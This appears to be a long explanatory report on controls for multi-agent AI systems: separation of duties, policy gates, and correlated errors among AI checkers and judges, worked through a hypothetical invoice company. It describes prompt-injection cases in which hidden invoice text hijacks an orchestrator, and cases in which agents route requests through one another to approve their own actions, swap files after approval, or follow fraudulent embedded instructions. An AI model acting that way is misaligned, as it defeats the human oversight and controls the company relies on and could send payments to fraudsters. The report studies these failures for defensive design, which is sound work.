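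Zhu and Wang built and tested the prototype themselves. They ran 32 planned decisions through two different interfaces, and all 64 came out as intended. Their separate checking program accepted the 64 genuine records and rejected all 28 they had falsified. However, the prototype doesn't verify callers' identities, which a real system would have to do. Their mathematical proofs also assume that every consequential action goes through the broker. If a processing agent can log in to the bank's website with a saved password, the ledger gives no protection against it.

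### Why job titles don't separate duties

Once each agent has an identity, the company can require one agent to request a payment and another to approve it. Microsoft's guidance for companies that build agents gives an example from financial services, where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. Whether this separates the duties depends on who instructs the two agents.

At the invoice company, an orchestrator assigns an invoice to a processing agent and then the check to a checking agent. Suppose a forged invoice contains hidden text that misleads the orchestrator. The orchestrator tells the processing agent to propose the payment, and it tells the checking agent that somebody has already verified the bank details, so only the amount needs checking. Both agents do their assigned jobs and the log shows two names, but the orchestrator has effectively both requested and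 approved the payment.

Agents can get the same result without an orchestrator. Suppose checking agents may approve a change to a supplier's bank details but not request one. A checking agent can still get a change made by asking a processing agent to file the request and then approving it. It may only be trying to finish a task that the rule has blocked. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an analysis by the company Kovrr, which notes that a human can't approve their own request but "Agents can, by routing through each other."

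People can also do each other favours, but a clerk might find such a request odd and refuse it, while a processing agent may have no instruction to object.

### Tracing requester and approver to whoever controls them

The company can close both routes by checking who controls the two agents rather than what it calls them. The procedure below extends Zhu and Wang's test for approvers to every consequential action.

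```
CONTROLLERS(x):
    result = {x}
    repeat until nothing new turns up:
        for each member m of result:
            add every person, program or agent that can, acting alone,
            give m orders or change its instructions, model, tools,
            memory or credentials
    return result

DECIDE(action):
    if action is not on the list of consequential actions:
        return ALLOW
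    askers   = everyone who started the request or passed it on
    approver = whoever approved it
    if the inventory has no current record for any of them:
        return REFUSE
    shared = parties in both CONTROLLERS(askers) and CONTROLLERS(approver)
    remove from shared any party on the published list of exceptions
    if shared is not empty:
        return REFUSE, and report shared to the auditor
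    return ALLOW, for this exact action and only once
```

Each agent counts as one of its own controllers, so the procedure rejects an agent's approval of its own request. It also rejects a checker's approval of a request that the checker asked another agent to file, provided the log shows where the request started.

Without the words "acting alone", the search would always reach the chief executive and the procedure would reject everything. If changing the checkers' instructions requires two people's consent, neither of them controls the checkers by this definition. The company doesn't count as a party, because it acts only through people.

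Model developers are harder to deal with, because a developer whose models run both agents can change both. The company can use models from two developers or put the single developer on the list of exceptions. It should publish that list with the results, since the check doesn't protect against anyone on it.

An ordinary program should run this procedure, not another agent. Jing notes that a security standard from OWASP, a non-profit group for software security, requires application logic or a policy engine, never the model, to decide what an agent may access. But the program still relies on a complete inventory. If the record for Checker-037 leaves out an administrator who can edit its instructions, the procedure will approve payments it should refuse.

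### The procedure at the invoice company

Each of the company's 20 orchestrators directs an average of 25 processing agents and four checking agents. If every payment counts as consequential, the procedure rejects all 100,000 approvals in the first month, because the same orchestrator directs both the agent that processes a payment and the agent that checks it.

The company can reassign the orchestrators so that 16 direct only processing agents, about 31 each, and four direct only checkers, 20 each. The procedure would still block every payment, because a single administrator account can edit the instructions of all 20 orchestrators. Replacing that account with two that belong to different employees would not unblock the payments, because both employees take orders from the finance director, who might want to pay a false supplier.

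The company fixes this by changing its human organisation. It moves the checkers and their administrator under the head of internal audit, who reports to the board, and requires a board member to co-sign any change to the checkers' instructions. Payments can now pass. The four human reviewers must also lose any power to instruct the processing agents, because otherwise they would be approving requests they could have ordered.

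A processing agent can still influence the checker through what it writes. The company can reduce this risk by letting processing agents send only fixed fields, such as the supplier's number, the amount and the account, and no comments. The invoice could still influence both agents, because the supplier wrote it and both agents read it. A two-day hold on first payments to new accounts would still help, because no wording on the invoice can change the hold.

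If the inventory is accurate, passing the procedure shows that no single party outside the exceptions could have ordered both the request and the approval. The agents could still communicate secretly, or make the same mistakes because they share a model.

### Measured benefits and costs

Jing, an independent researcher in China, built a system that separates one agent's duties and measured the benefits and drawbacks of the separation. A planner drafts an action, such as deleting a file. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a human. An executor carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the records on a schedule. The gate is an ordinary program that follows 17 rules, not a second language model, and the agent can't change the gate or its rules.

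Each approval covers the exact contents of a file and works only once. Jing added both features after tests showed they were necessary. The first version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval for a harmless file, swap in a different one and run it. Two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file, and none ran after the fix. In total, the tests revealed four defects that a review of the design had missed. Auditors therefore have good reason to ask a company for the results of real attacks on its controls, not only a diagram of them.

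The benchmark had 313 cases. The table shows the results for 117 attacks that disguised a forbidden action and for 54 normal tasks.

| Set-up | Attacks that got through | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 98.3% | 100% |
| Simple gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 100% |
| Full design with all four roles | 30.8% | 100% |
| Full design plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 88.9% |

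A sandbox is a limit the operating system places on what a program can change. The last large drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, therefore comes from the sandbox rather than from separating duties, as Jing acknowledges. The 7.7% is also partly simulated. When Jing ran the relevant attacks for real, five of 66 took effect, which is almost the same rate, but they were not the attacks the simulation had predicted.

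The main drawback was that the system blocked six of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 22%. All six were blocked because the gate and the sandbox used different lists of permitted folders. If the invoice company wrongly blocked the same share of its invoices, its four reviewers would have 11,100 extra cases a month and about three and a half minutes for each, even if they did no other work. Processing invoices differs from file operations, so the company would have to measure its own rate.

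The gate was cheap to run because it uses no language model. Putting the same kind of decision to a hosted model cost $0.22 on average, or $22,000 a month for 100,000 decisions. Checking an old approval became slow as the records grew. With 50,000 entries it took 676 milliseconds, which Jing reduced to 228 by improving the search. A more serious problem for a company with 600 agents was that the system lost 31% of its records when eight programs wrote to the log at once. A lock that made the programs take turns stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

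Jing also tried the simplest alternative, instructing a model to get approval before doing anything dangerous. Claude Opus 5 let through 90% of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 95% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. Jing counted a request for confirmation as letting the attack through, on the assumption that the agent would answer its own request. The figures therefore show that the instruction gives little protection if an agent can approve its own actions, but they don't show how often the models ignored it.

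Jing designed the system, wrote the attacks and ran the tests on a single computer, so someone else needs to reproduce the results. Jing also left out collusion between agents, which is what the invoice company has to worry about.

### The "Team of Rivals"

*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of more than 50 agents for analysing financial data, in which language models check each other. The five researchers tested it on real customers' work, and all of them work for Isotopes AI, the company that built it. A planner breaks the user's request into steps and writes down in advance the criteria a successful result must meet. Once the user approves the plan, executors write and run the code, and critics compare the results with the criteria. Any critic can veto a result, which sends the work back for another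 attempt, and an executor can't declare its own work finished.

In one case, the system compared nine invoices from three suppliers with a company's recorded expenses. The critics found that the code had failed to extract invoice numbers from one supplier's documents, dates from another's and totals from the third's. The files would have looked complete even with these details missing, and the errors could have passed into the accounts. After several retries, the system matched eight invoices and correctly reported that payment for the ninth was still pending.

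Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also gave a similar task to a single agent ten times, and it found the right discrepancy six times. The full system was right in 18 of 20 attempts, though it took about four minutes instead of one or two. The difference is encouraging, but with so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. When they asked the single agent to verify five answers that were already correct, it changed three to wrong ones.

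The system's builders report a 92.1% success rate over 522 customer sessions, counting a session as a success if the user didn't reject the answer. The critics accepted the first attempt in 130 sessions and a later one in 351, and the user rejected the result in the other 41. The true share of correct answers could be lower, because a session would count as a success even if the user overlooked a wrong figure. The builders also don't know how often the critics rejected work that was fine.

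Repeat attempts reportedly used 38.6% of all computing credits in the sessions that needed them. They added about 63% to the credits used by the first attempts alone. A company budgeting for such a system should use the 63% figure.

The separation of duties is weakest at the planner, which writes the criteria and picks the team for each job, including the critics. It therefore has power over both the agents that do the work and the agents that judge it. This arrangement passes the procedure above only if the user's approval is a real second decision, which requires the user to read the criteria and know which critics will apply them. Approving by reflex doesn't count, and @IT reports that NIST expects people to do this when agents ask too often.

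Vijayaraghavan and colleagues run the agents that write code and the agents that criticise it on models from different developers, which adds a safeguard that control over instructions can't provide. They hope one model will catch errors the other misses. They calculated how many errors escape by assuming that the layers of critics fail independently, but they didn't test that assumption.

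## Measuring whether the checkers make the same mistakes

"Team of Rivals" assumes that its layers of critics fail independently. Under that assumption, if two critics each miss 10% of errors, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, get past both. This calculation is correct only if the second critic is no more likely to miss an error that the first one missed than any other error. A company can test whether this is true of its own agents, and it has most reason to do so when a checker runs on the same model as the agent it checks.

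### The chance that both agents miss a fault

Suppose 1,000 faulty invoices reach the invoice company. The processing agents miss 100 of them, and a checking agent that looked at all 1,000 would also miss 100. If the misses are unrelated, the checker misses a tenth of the 100 that got past the processing agents, so the company pays ten faulty invoices. If both miss the same ones, it pays all 100.

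Most real cases lie somewhere in between, and error correlation shows where. Give each agent a score of 1 for a fault it misses and 0 for a fault it catches, and let pA and pB be the shares of faults that agents A and B miss. The covariance of the two scores is the share that both miss minus pA·pB, the share that both would miss by chance. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho). A score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so rearranging gives:

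*share missed by both = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1 − pA)·pB(1 − pB))*

When both agents miss 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The share missed by both is 1% at a correlation of 0, about 5% at 0.44 and 10% at 1. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies the formula to an AI agent and the agent that audits it, and derives the value of 0.44 from a published test of nine models. At that value, the company pays about 50 of the 1,000 faulty invoices. The checker still catches 90% of all faults, but only half of those the processing agents missed, which are the only ones the company needs it to catch.

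The correlation can be misleading when the two agents have different error rates. Suppose the processing agents miss 2% of faults and the checker misses 10%. If the checker accepts all of the processing agents' errors, both miss the same 2% of faults, but the correlation is only 0.43. That looks moderate, even though the checker catches none of the processing agents' errors. An auditor should therefore also ask for a simpler figure, the share of the processing agents' errors that the checker accepts.

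### What a panel of checkers is worth

A company might hope to fix this by having several checkers look at each invoice and vote. How much information do n checkers give if every pair has the same correlation ρ? One checker's score has a variance of p(1 − p). The sum of n scores contains n of these variances and n(n − 1) covariances of ρ·p(1 − p) each. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of checkers that miss a fault:

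*p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]*

For m independent checkers the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of checkers:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Survey statisticians have used this formula since the 1960s, because five people from one household tell a pollster less about a country than five strangers do. As n grows, the effective number rises toward a limit of 1/ρ. At a measured correlation of 0.391, eight checkers are equivalent to 2.14 independent ones. All 80 of the invoice company's checkers would be equivalent to 2.51, and an unlimited number to 2.56.

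The 80 checkers would be equivalent to 2.51 independent ones only if they all checked the same invoice. The company sends each invoice to one checker, so every payment gets two opinions, the processing agent's and the checker's. At the same correlation, those two are equivalent to 1.44 independent opinions.

The effective number describes how much a panel's average vote varies by chance. It doesn't directly give the probability that the panel catches a fault, and two panels with the same effective number can perform quite differently.

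### Measurements on real models

The value of 0.391 comes from an experiment with AI "judges", models that grade text. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 1,000 items from each of three collections of language puzzles. In the main collection, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already answered each item, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

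The nine judges' votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, only 0.2 percentage points above the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli then simulated nine judges that voted independently but had the same individual error rates as the real ones, including higher rates on items that people found hard. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time.

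Agreement among all nine judges was also weaker evidence than it looked. They gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong, an error rate of 9.1%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

The other collections gave similar results, as did RewardBench, a separate test in which judges pick the better of two AI answers:

| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if judges were independent |
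|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, mixed sources (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, a second source (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better AI answer (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Changing the wording of the instructions hardly affected the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94, perhaps because their reasoning led to the same mistakes. Using judges from different developers helped only a little. Pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16. A company therefore can't tell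 from the developers' names which two models will complement each other.

Kohli puts a human panel at 5.79 effective votes on the main collection and at 4.78 and 4.03 on the other two, about twice the models' figures. These numbers come from a simulation that drew ten answers per item from the pooled human responses, so they don't describe ten particular people. The comparison also favours humans, because it defines the human majority's answer as correct, so only the models' majority can be wrong. I expect real reviewers to be less alike than models, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

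Ambiguity is not the main explanation for the shared errors. Many of the puzzles are ambiguous, so some of these errors could be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third on which people disagreed most. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, but it measures something slightly different. It uses the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. On the first leaderboard this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong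 answers at random. On the second it was 60%, compared with 33%.

A company can have the checker work out the amount for itself before it sees the proposed payment. Any mismatch then shows that at least one agent is wrong, so an error goes through only if both agents arrive at the same wrong amount. These results suggest that models do this far more often than chance would predict.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different developers. A company that upgrades both its worker and its checker could therefore have fewer errors overall but catch a smaller share of them. One pair of models, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has disclosed a connection between the models. An auditor who relied on vendor names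 would have treated the two models as independent.

Shared errors can also lead every checker to reject the same people. In a third part of the study, 20 models rated how well job applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions. The researchers simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the models' rankings were unrelated. At the invoice company, every checker could likewise reject an honest supplier's invoice because its format is unusual.

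### Panels that helped

In *SynthAVE*, Amazon researchers Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) got a better result from a panel hardly more independent than Kohli's. They gave 12,726 artificial product descriptions to 21 judges, which were seven models each run with three different sets of instructions. Each judge decided whether a claim about the product, such as "colour: silver", was correct, incorrect or impossible to tell from the description. The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Even so, their majority was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best judge and 88.0% for the average one.

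Some of that lead comes from how the researchers defined the correct answer. The program that created each product description also labeled it. When the panel's majority agreed with that label, as it did for 88.9% of products, the researchers accepted the label without human review. The panel was therefore marked correct on all of these products, and any judge who disagreed was marked wrong. An expert re-examined 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12. Applying the error rates from this audit to all the accepted labels would lower the panel's score by about two points. The best judge would have matched the panel only if it had been right on about three quarters of the products whose accepted labels were wrong. That seems unlikely, so the panel probably did beat its best member, though perhaps by less than three points.

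In the same experiment, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 when they used the same model and 0.34 when they used different models. Three judges using models from three developers were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three sets of instructions. Giving a copy of the worker's model a new job title and prompt is the easiest way to vary the checkers, but it seems to help the least.

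*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for voting. Three models read images of official web pages about nine chemicals and listed the hazard statements, with ten runs per chemical for each model. On the seven chemicals with at least two statements, a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed in 30 of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in seven of 69 and GPT-5-mini in none. A majority vote on each statement failed only once, so voting masked 36 of the 37 failures.

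If the two weaker models had failed independently, they would have failed together in about three runs, and the vote would have failed each time. Their errors overlapped, if anything, less than chance would predict. But Gemini's failures all came from one chemical, and Qwen got the same three wrong every time, so the evidence for unrelated errors comes from four difficult pages rather than 37 separate events. GPT-5-mini alone would have done slightly better than the vote.

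A panel beats its best member if the others correct that member's errors more often than they outvote its right answers. A company can't use the effective number to predict which will happen more often. But it needs cases with known answers to pick the best member in advance. A company without them may reasonably prefer a panel, since both of these panels protected well against choosing a poor checker.

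### Combining the answers

Kohli tried to make up for related errors by giving more accurate judges more weight and by using a statistical method that estimates each judge's error pattern. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose judges err independently. If all the judges have misread a sentence, no weighting of their votes will recover the right answer.

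The program that counts the votes can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues write the panel's failure rate as the counter's failure rate plus the chance that the counter works but a majority of agents fail. Adding agents reduces only the second part. In their model, a counter that fails 5% of the time would remove most of voting's advantage over the middle model.

If checkers give scores instead of votes, averaging them is risky. Suppose three checkers rate how suspicious an invoice is from 0 to 10, and the company stops any invoice that averages 7 or more. Two checkers give it 8 and 9, but the third produces garbled output, which the program records as 0. The average falls to 5.7 and the invoice goes through, although the median is still 8. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) found in *ROPOLL* that the smallest of 13 judges produced unreadable output on up to 33% of one set of prompts. They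 recommend a type of median that works as long as fewer than half of the judges fail. But they measured correlations of 0.45 to 0.53 between the judges' failures, which makes it more likely that at least half will fail at once.

### The common-cause model and its disputed floor

Two checkers can make related errors even when they share no components. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson examined 27 versions of a program that different people had written independently from one specification. As Ghanem and Al-Bander recount, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers explained such results by the difficulty of the inputs, since many programmers will mishandle a difficult case even when they work separately. By the same reasoning, two models with nothing in common may both misread a badly scanned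 invoice, and perhaps a human checker would too.

Engineers who design backup systems for dangerous plants often use a different explanation, the common-cause model. Two pumps may both fail because they share a power supply. Applied to checkers, the model says that with probability γ (gamma) a shared weakness makes all of them miss a fault. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability q. One checker's miss rate is then γ + (1 − γ)q, and the chance that k checkers all miss the fault is:

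*γ + (1 − γ)·qᵏ*

As the company adds checkers, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same and sets a floor that no number of related checkers can get below. With a miss rate of 10% and the correlation of 0.44, Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate a floor of about 4.6%, so nearly half of one checker's misses would come from shared weaknesses. Under an international safety standard, the expected share is only 0.5% to 5% for backup electronics of deliberately different design.

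Taiko Toeda, who re-ran their calculations, showed that the same data also fit a model with no floor. In this one, every fault has its own difficulty, and the checkers miss it independently given that difficulty. A few faults are very hard, but none is certain to defeat everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept the point and now describe 4.6% as the highest floor the data allow. The two models agree exactly for one and two checkers and then diverge:

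| Agents that look at the fault | All miss it, common-cause model | All miss it, difficulty model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Nine related agents would let through 46 of 1,000 faulty invoices under one model and 9 under the other. An auditor can't tell which model is right by measuring pairs of checkers, and so needs at least three checkers looking at the same faults.

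Kohli's main collection allows a rough test because all nine judges answered every item. Their average error rate was 32.5% and their correlation was 0.391. From these figures, the common-cause model predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 158 of the 1,000 items and all right on about 116. The difficulty model predicts about 47 and 288. The actual counts were 51 and 290, so the difficulty model fits these puzzles very well and the simple common-cause model doesn't. A small floor could still exist. Language puzzles also range gradually from easy to hard, while a hidden instruction in an invoice that hijacks one model may hijack every copy of it. The common-cause model could be much more accurate for attacks like that, but nobody seems to have measured this for a worker and its auditor.

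Under either model, one very different checker is worth at least as much as a crowd of similar ones. Together, two agents with unrelated errors would miss 1% of the faults. Nine related agents would miss far more under the common-cause model and about as many under the difficulty model. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, though, that the errors of a model from another vendor won't be unrelated enough to reach 1%.

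*The Six Sigma Agent*, which has several models do each task and vote on the result, claims more reliability than its mathematics supports when agents make the same mistakes. The paper aims for 3.4 errors per million tasks and claims to tolerate an error correlation of 0.99. But its own upper bound on the error rate includes the correlation multiplied by a single agent's error rate. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time, a correlation of 0.01 adds 500 errors per million to the bound, about 150 times the target. At 0.99, the bound is almost 5%, no better than one agent. The real system might do better than this worst case, but the paper's mathematics can guarantee the target only for correlations below about 0.00007. The values measured in the studies above are thousands of times higher.

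### A measuring procedure for the invoice company

None of these published correlations can stand in for a measurement at the company itself. They come from puzzles, product descriptions and chemical data, and mostly from models that developers have since replaced. The company can run its own test in about six steps:

1. Someone who doesn't instruct the agents makes 1,000 faulty invoices by altering old ones. The faults should include wrong amounts, unclear currencies, duplicates with a new payee, forged changes of bank details and hidden instructions.
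2. The company mixes these with ordinary invoices, so that the agents can't easily recognise a test, and blocks the resulting payments at the last step.
3. The processing agents handle them as usual. The tester keeps every faulty invoice for which they propose a payment. These are the worker's actual errors.
4. Each candidate checker examines all of these errors separately, without seeing the other checkers' answers. The tester records which ones it accepts.
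5. Each checker also examines a sample of correct payments, because a checker that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
6. The tester counts the errors accepted by every pair and every group of three checkers.

Companies are most likely to skip step 3, because it is easier to invent wrong payments and show them to the checker. But a checker may catch invented errors well and still accept the errors its own model makes. Anthropic's test of its code reviewer has this weakness because it used old bugs that human engineers had missed. Running both tests is useful, because a checker that accepts 10% of invented errors and 60% of real ones probably makes the same mistakes as the worker.

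Suppose the processing agents get 100 of the 1,000 planted invoices wrong, and four kinds of checker examine those errors. The results below are invented:

| Checker | Worker's errors accepted | Errors accepted by both this checker and the copy | Correct payments rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the worker's model | 60 | 60 | 2% |
| Another developer's model | 40 | 35 | 3% |
| Program that compares the amount and account with company records | 45 | 15 | 1% |
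| Human reviewer | 30 | 20 | 1% |

On its own, the program is a worse checker than the other developer's model. But if the company already uses the copy, adding the program leaves 15 errors and adding the other model leaves 35, because the copy rejects most of the errors that the program accepts. The company should therefore choose its second checker by the third column, not the second. The human reviewer is the best single checker here, but four people can't read 100,000 invoices a month, and each percentage point of wrongly rejected payments would send them about 1,000 more cases.

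A program like this one contains no language model, so hidden text in an invoice can't give it new instructions, and it always gives the same answer for the same input. It will still share some errors with the agents if it gets its data through the same faulty connection, or if the person who wrote it misunderstood the company's rules in the same way as the person who instructed the agents. It also checks only what it was written to check, so a program that compares amounts and accounts won't detect that a supplier has billed for work nobody ordered.

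With only 100 errors, the results are approximate. A checker that accepts 60 of them may have a true acceptance rate of about 50% to 70%, and one that accepts none could still have a true rate of 3%. The tester should report each type of error separately, since an average can hide one type that every checker accepts. The company has to repeat the test whenever the worker's or the checker's model changes, because an upgrade can make their errors more alike even if the instructions stay the same.

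Planted faults reveal errors only where the tester knows the truth and the agents could have discovered it. If someone has recorded a delivery that never happened in the company's records, a copy of the agent, a rival's model, a program and a person may all rely on that record and approve the payment, even if their errors are otherwise unrelated.

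## Tracing agreeing reports back to their evidence

Suppose a forger breaks into the mailbox of one of the invoice company's suppliers and writes that the supplier has changed banks. A clerk believes the email and enters the new account number in the supplier record. The forger then sends an invoice with the same account number. Three checkers examine it: a copy of the processing agent's model, a model from another developer, and a program without AI. Each compares the account number on the invoice with the one in the supplier record, finds a match, and approves the payment.

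None of the three misread anything, but the record they relied on is false. All three approvals have the same evidence root, meaning an original observation or document on which one or more reports are ultimately based. Here it is the forged email. Three reports with one root may be hardly stronger evidence than one report, so an auditor who sees checkers agree has to find out what each of them looked at.

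### When another report adds nothing

In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, applies the idea to evidence. Let Θ (theta) be the fact in question, here whether the account belongs to the supplier. R stands for the reports the company has already accepted, and Z for a new one. The new report adds nothing if

*I(Θ; Z | R) = 0*

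The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much, on average, someone who already has R learns about Θ from Z. If it is zero, the new report should not change that person's belief. The wording doesn't matter, so a long report with its own arguments can add nothing, and two identical sentences can be strong evidence if they are based on different observations.

The company wants a program that reads the reports and discards the copies. Bara uses two situations to prove that no such program can always be right. In both, the account is equally likely to be genuine or forged before anyone examines it, each report is right 70% of the time, and the company receives two reports, each consisting of the word "genuine".

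In the first situation, the second agent copied the first, so its report adds no evidence and the probability that the account is genuine stays at 70%. In the second situation, the agents used unrelated evidence. Both would be right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Since both agents reported "genuine", the probability that the account is genuine is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84.5%.

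A program that sees only the reports has the same input in both situations, so it must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. The best compromise is about 77%, which is 7 points off in each. A cleverer program wouldn't do better, because the reports don't contain the missing information. Similar wording can be a clue to copying, as Bara acknowledges, but it can't always show whether the reports were copied.

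### How much one document can yield

Counting all reports from one document as a single report would be too strict, because a second agent may notice something the first overlooked. A model's training may also supply relevant information, for example that the account's country code is wrong for a French supplier. But no number of agents can get more information about the fact from a document than it contains.

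Bara puts numbers on this with a Gaussian model, in which errors follow a bell curve. A document gives some quantity with an error of variance σ². Each of *m* agents reads the document and adds a reading error of variance ν². If the reading errors are unrelated, the average of the agents' reports has an error variance of

*σ² + ν²/m*

Adding more agents shrinks the second term, ν²/m, towards zero. The first term, σ², stays the same because the document's error affects every agent that reads it. Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, can therefore never exceed 1/σ². If each agent read a separate document with an unrelated error, the variance would be (σ² + ν²)/m and would keep falling as agents were added.

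If the agents' reading errors are related, with a correlation of γ, the variance becomes

*σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m*

and can't fall below σ² + γν². A company that picks checkers with unrelated errors brings γ down to zero. It still needs a second document to reduce σ².

### Thirty-two reports from one memo

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a small Haiku-class model from Anthropic. Each agent read a short memo about a fictional company and worked out its quarterly revenue from three figures, two of which required some arithmetic. The true revenues averaged 500, and the memos were typically off by 50. Because the companies were fictional, the answers couldn't have been in the model's training data.

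A simple method treated all the reports as independent and calculated a range that should contain a company's true revenue 95% of the time. With one report, the range contained the true revenue for 94.0% of 300 companies. With 32 reports from the same memo, this fell to 26.3%. The range was too narrow because averaging the 32 reports reduced the typical error only from about 96 to 87, while the range implied an error of about 15.

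A second method accounted for the shared memo, and its ranges contained the truth 85.0% to 94.0% of the time. It still assumed that errors in reading the memo were unrelated, but their measured correlation was 0.72. Correcting for this correlation raised the share of ranges containing the truth to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara tried this correction only after seeing the simpler version fall short, though he estimated the correlation on a separate set of companies. With his estimates, the formula for the effective number of checkers gives about 1.2 independent reports for 32 readers of one memo.

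When all 16 reports came from one memo, the simple method's range contained the truth 40.0% of the time. When each report came from a different memo, the range contained the truth 92.7% of the time, the same rate as the method that kept track of the memos.

Bara also tried using a program to group reports with similar explanations and count each group once. Four reports came from either one memo or four, and Bara replaced their explanations with standard texts in similar or different wording, leaving the estimates unchanged. Different wording raised the number of groups by 1.43 on average. Going from one memo to four raised it by 0.04, which could be chance. At every similarity threshold, the program either merged at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo.

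Bara chose the wording to mislead the program, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use, but a forger would do the same. The experiments used one small model and one kind of document, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to invoices.

### Counting who could have falsified the evidence

The practical remedy is a gate, a program that stands between an agent's proposal and an irreversible action and counts independent sources instead of votes. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, designed one for paying invoices. It counts the smallest number of parties an attacker would have to corrupt to falsify every piece of evidence. For the changed bank account, the company might have the following:

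| Evidence that the account is right | Parties who could each falsify it alone |
|---|---|
| Invoice | Whoever controls the supplier's mailbox |
| Confirmation email | Whoever controls the supplier's mailbox |
| Supplier record | Whoever controls the supplier's mailbox, or the clerk who edits the record |
| Bank's confirmation of the account holder's name | The bank |

The first three rows count as one source because anyone who controls the mailbox could falsify all of them. The bank's confirmation is a second source. Having more agents read these documents doesn't add sources.

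Counting evidence roots alone would not be enough, because a forger with access to the mailbox can write two separate letters, each an original document with its own root. In tests by Pandey and colleagues, a gate that counted roots accepted a false value backed by two such originals, while a gate that counted the parties behind the roots did not.

If at most *k* parties are corrupt and each source depends on a different party, more than *k* agreeing sources can't all be false. With that many sources, the company can pay when they all agree and stop when any of them differs. To find the right value when they disagree, it needs more than 2*k* sources. For example, if at most one party is corrupt, the company needs two sources to detect a false value and three to identify the right one.

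Pandey and colleagues tested the gate with five models by hiding a fraudulent instruction in one of five documents. Claude Opus 4.8 ignored it. The other four models followed it every time they read that document on its own. Without the gate, these four models proposed the fraudulent payment in 72% to 100% of 54 attacks when they read all five documents together. The gate let none of the fraudulent payments through, and it held up at most 3.8% of payments when there was no attack.

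Few facts have that many sources, though. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people and organisations under sanctions and found that about three quarters appeared to rest on a single issuing authority, and only 15% on three or more. Of 450 software packages, 16% seemed to have three independent records of where their code came from, but two of the three always depended on GitHub, the platform that hosts the code, so no package had three independent records.

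A supplier's bank account usually has only one source, the supplier, so the gate requires the account to be on an approved list and the bank to confirm the holder's name, rather than counting sources. At the invoice company, the approved list is the supplier record that the clerk changed, so the company has to protect that list. It could have a reviewer phone the supplier about every change, using the number in the original signed contract. If 1,000 of the month's 100,000 invoices involved a new or changed account and each call took five minutes, the calls would take about 83 of the four reviewers' 640 working hours.

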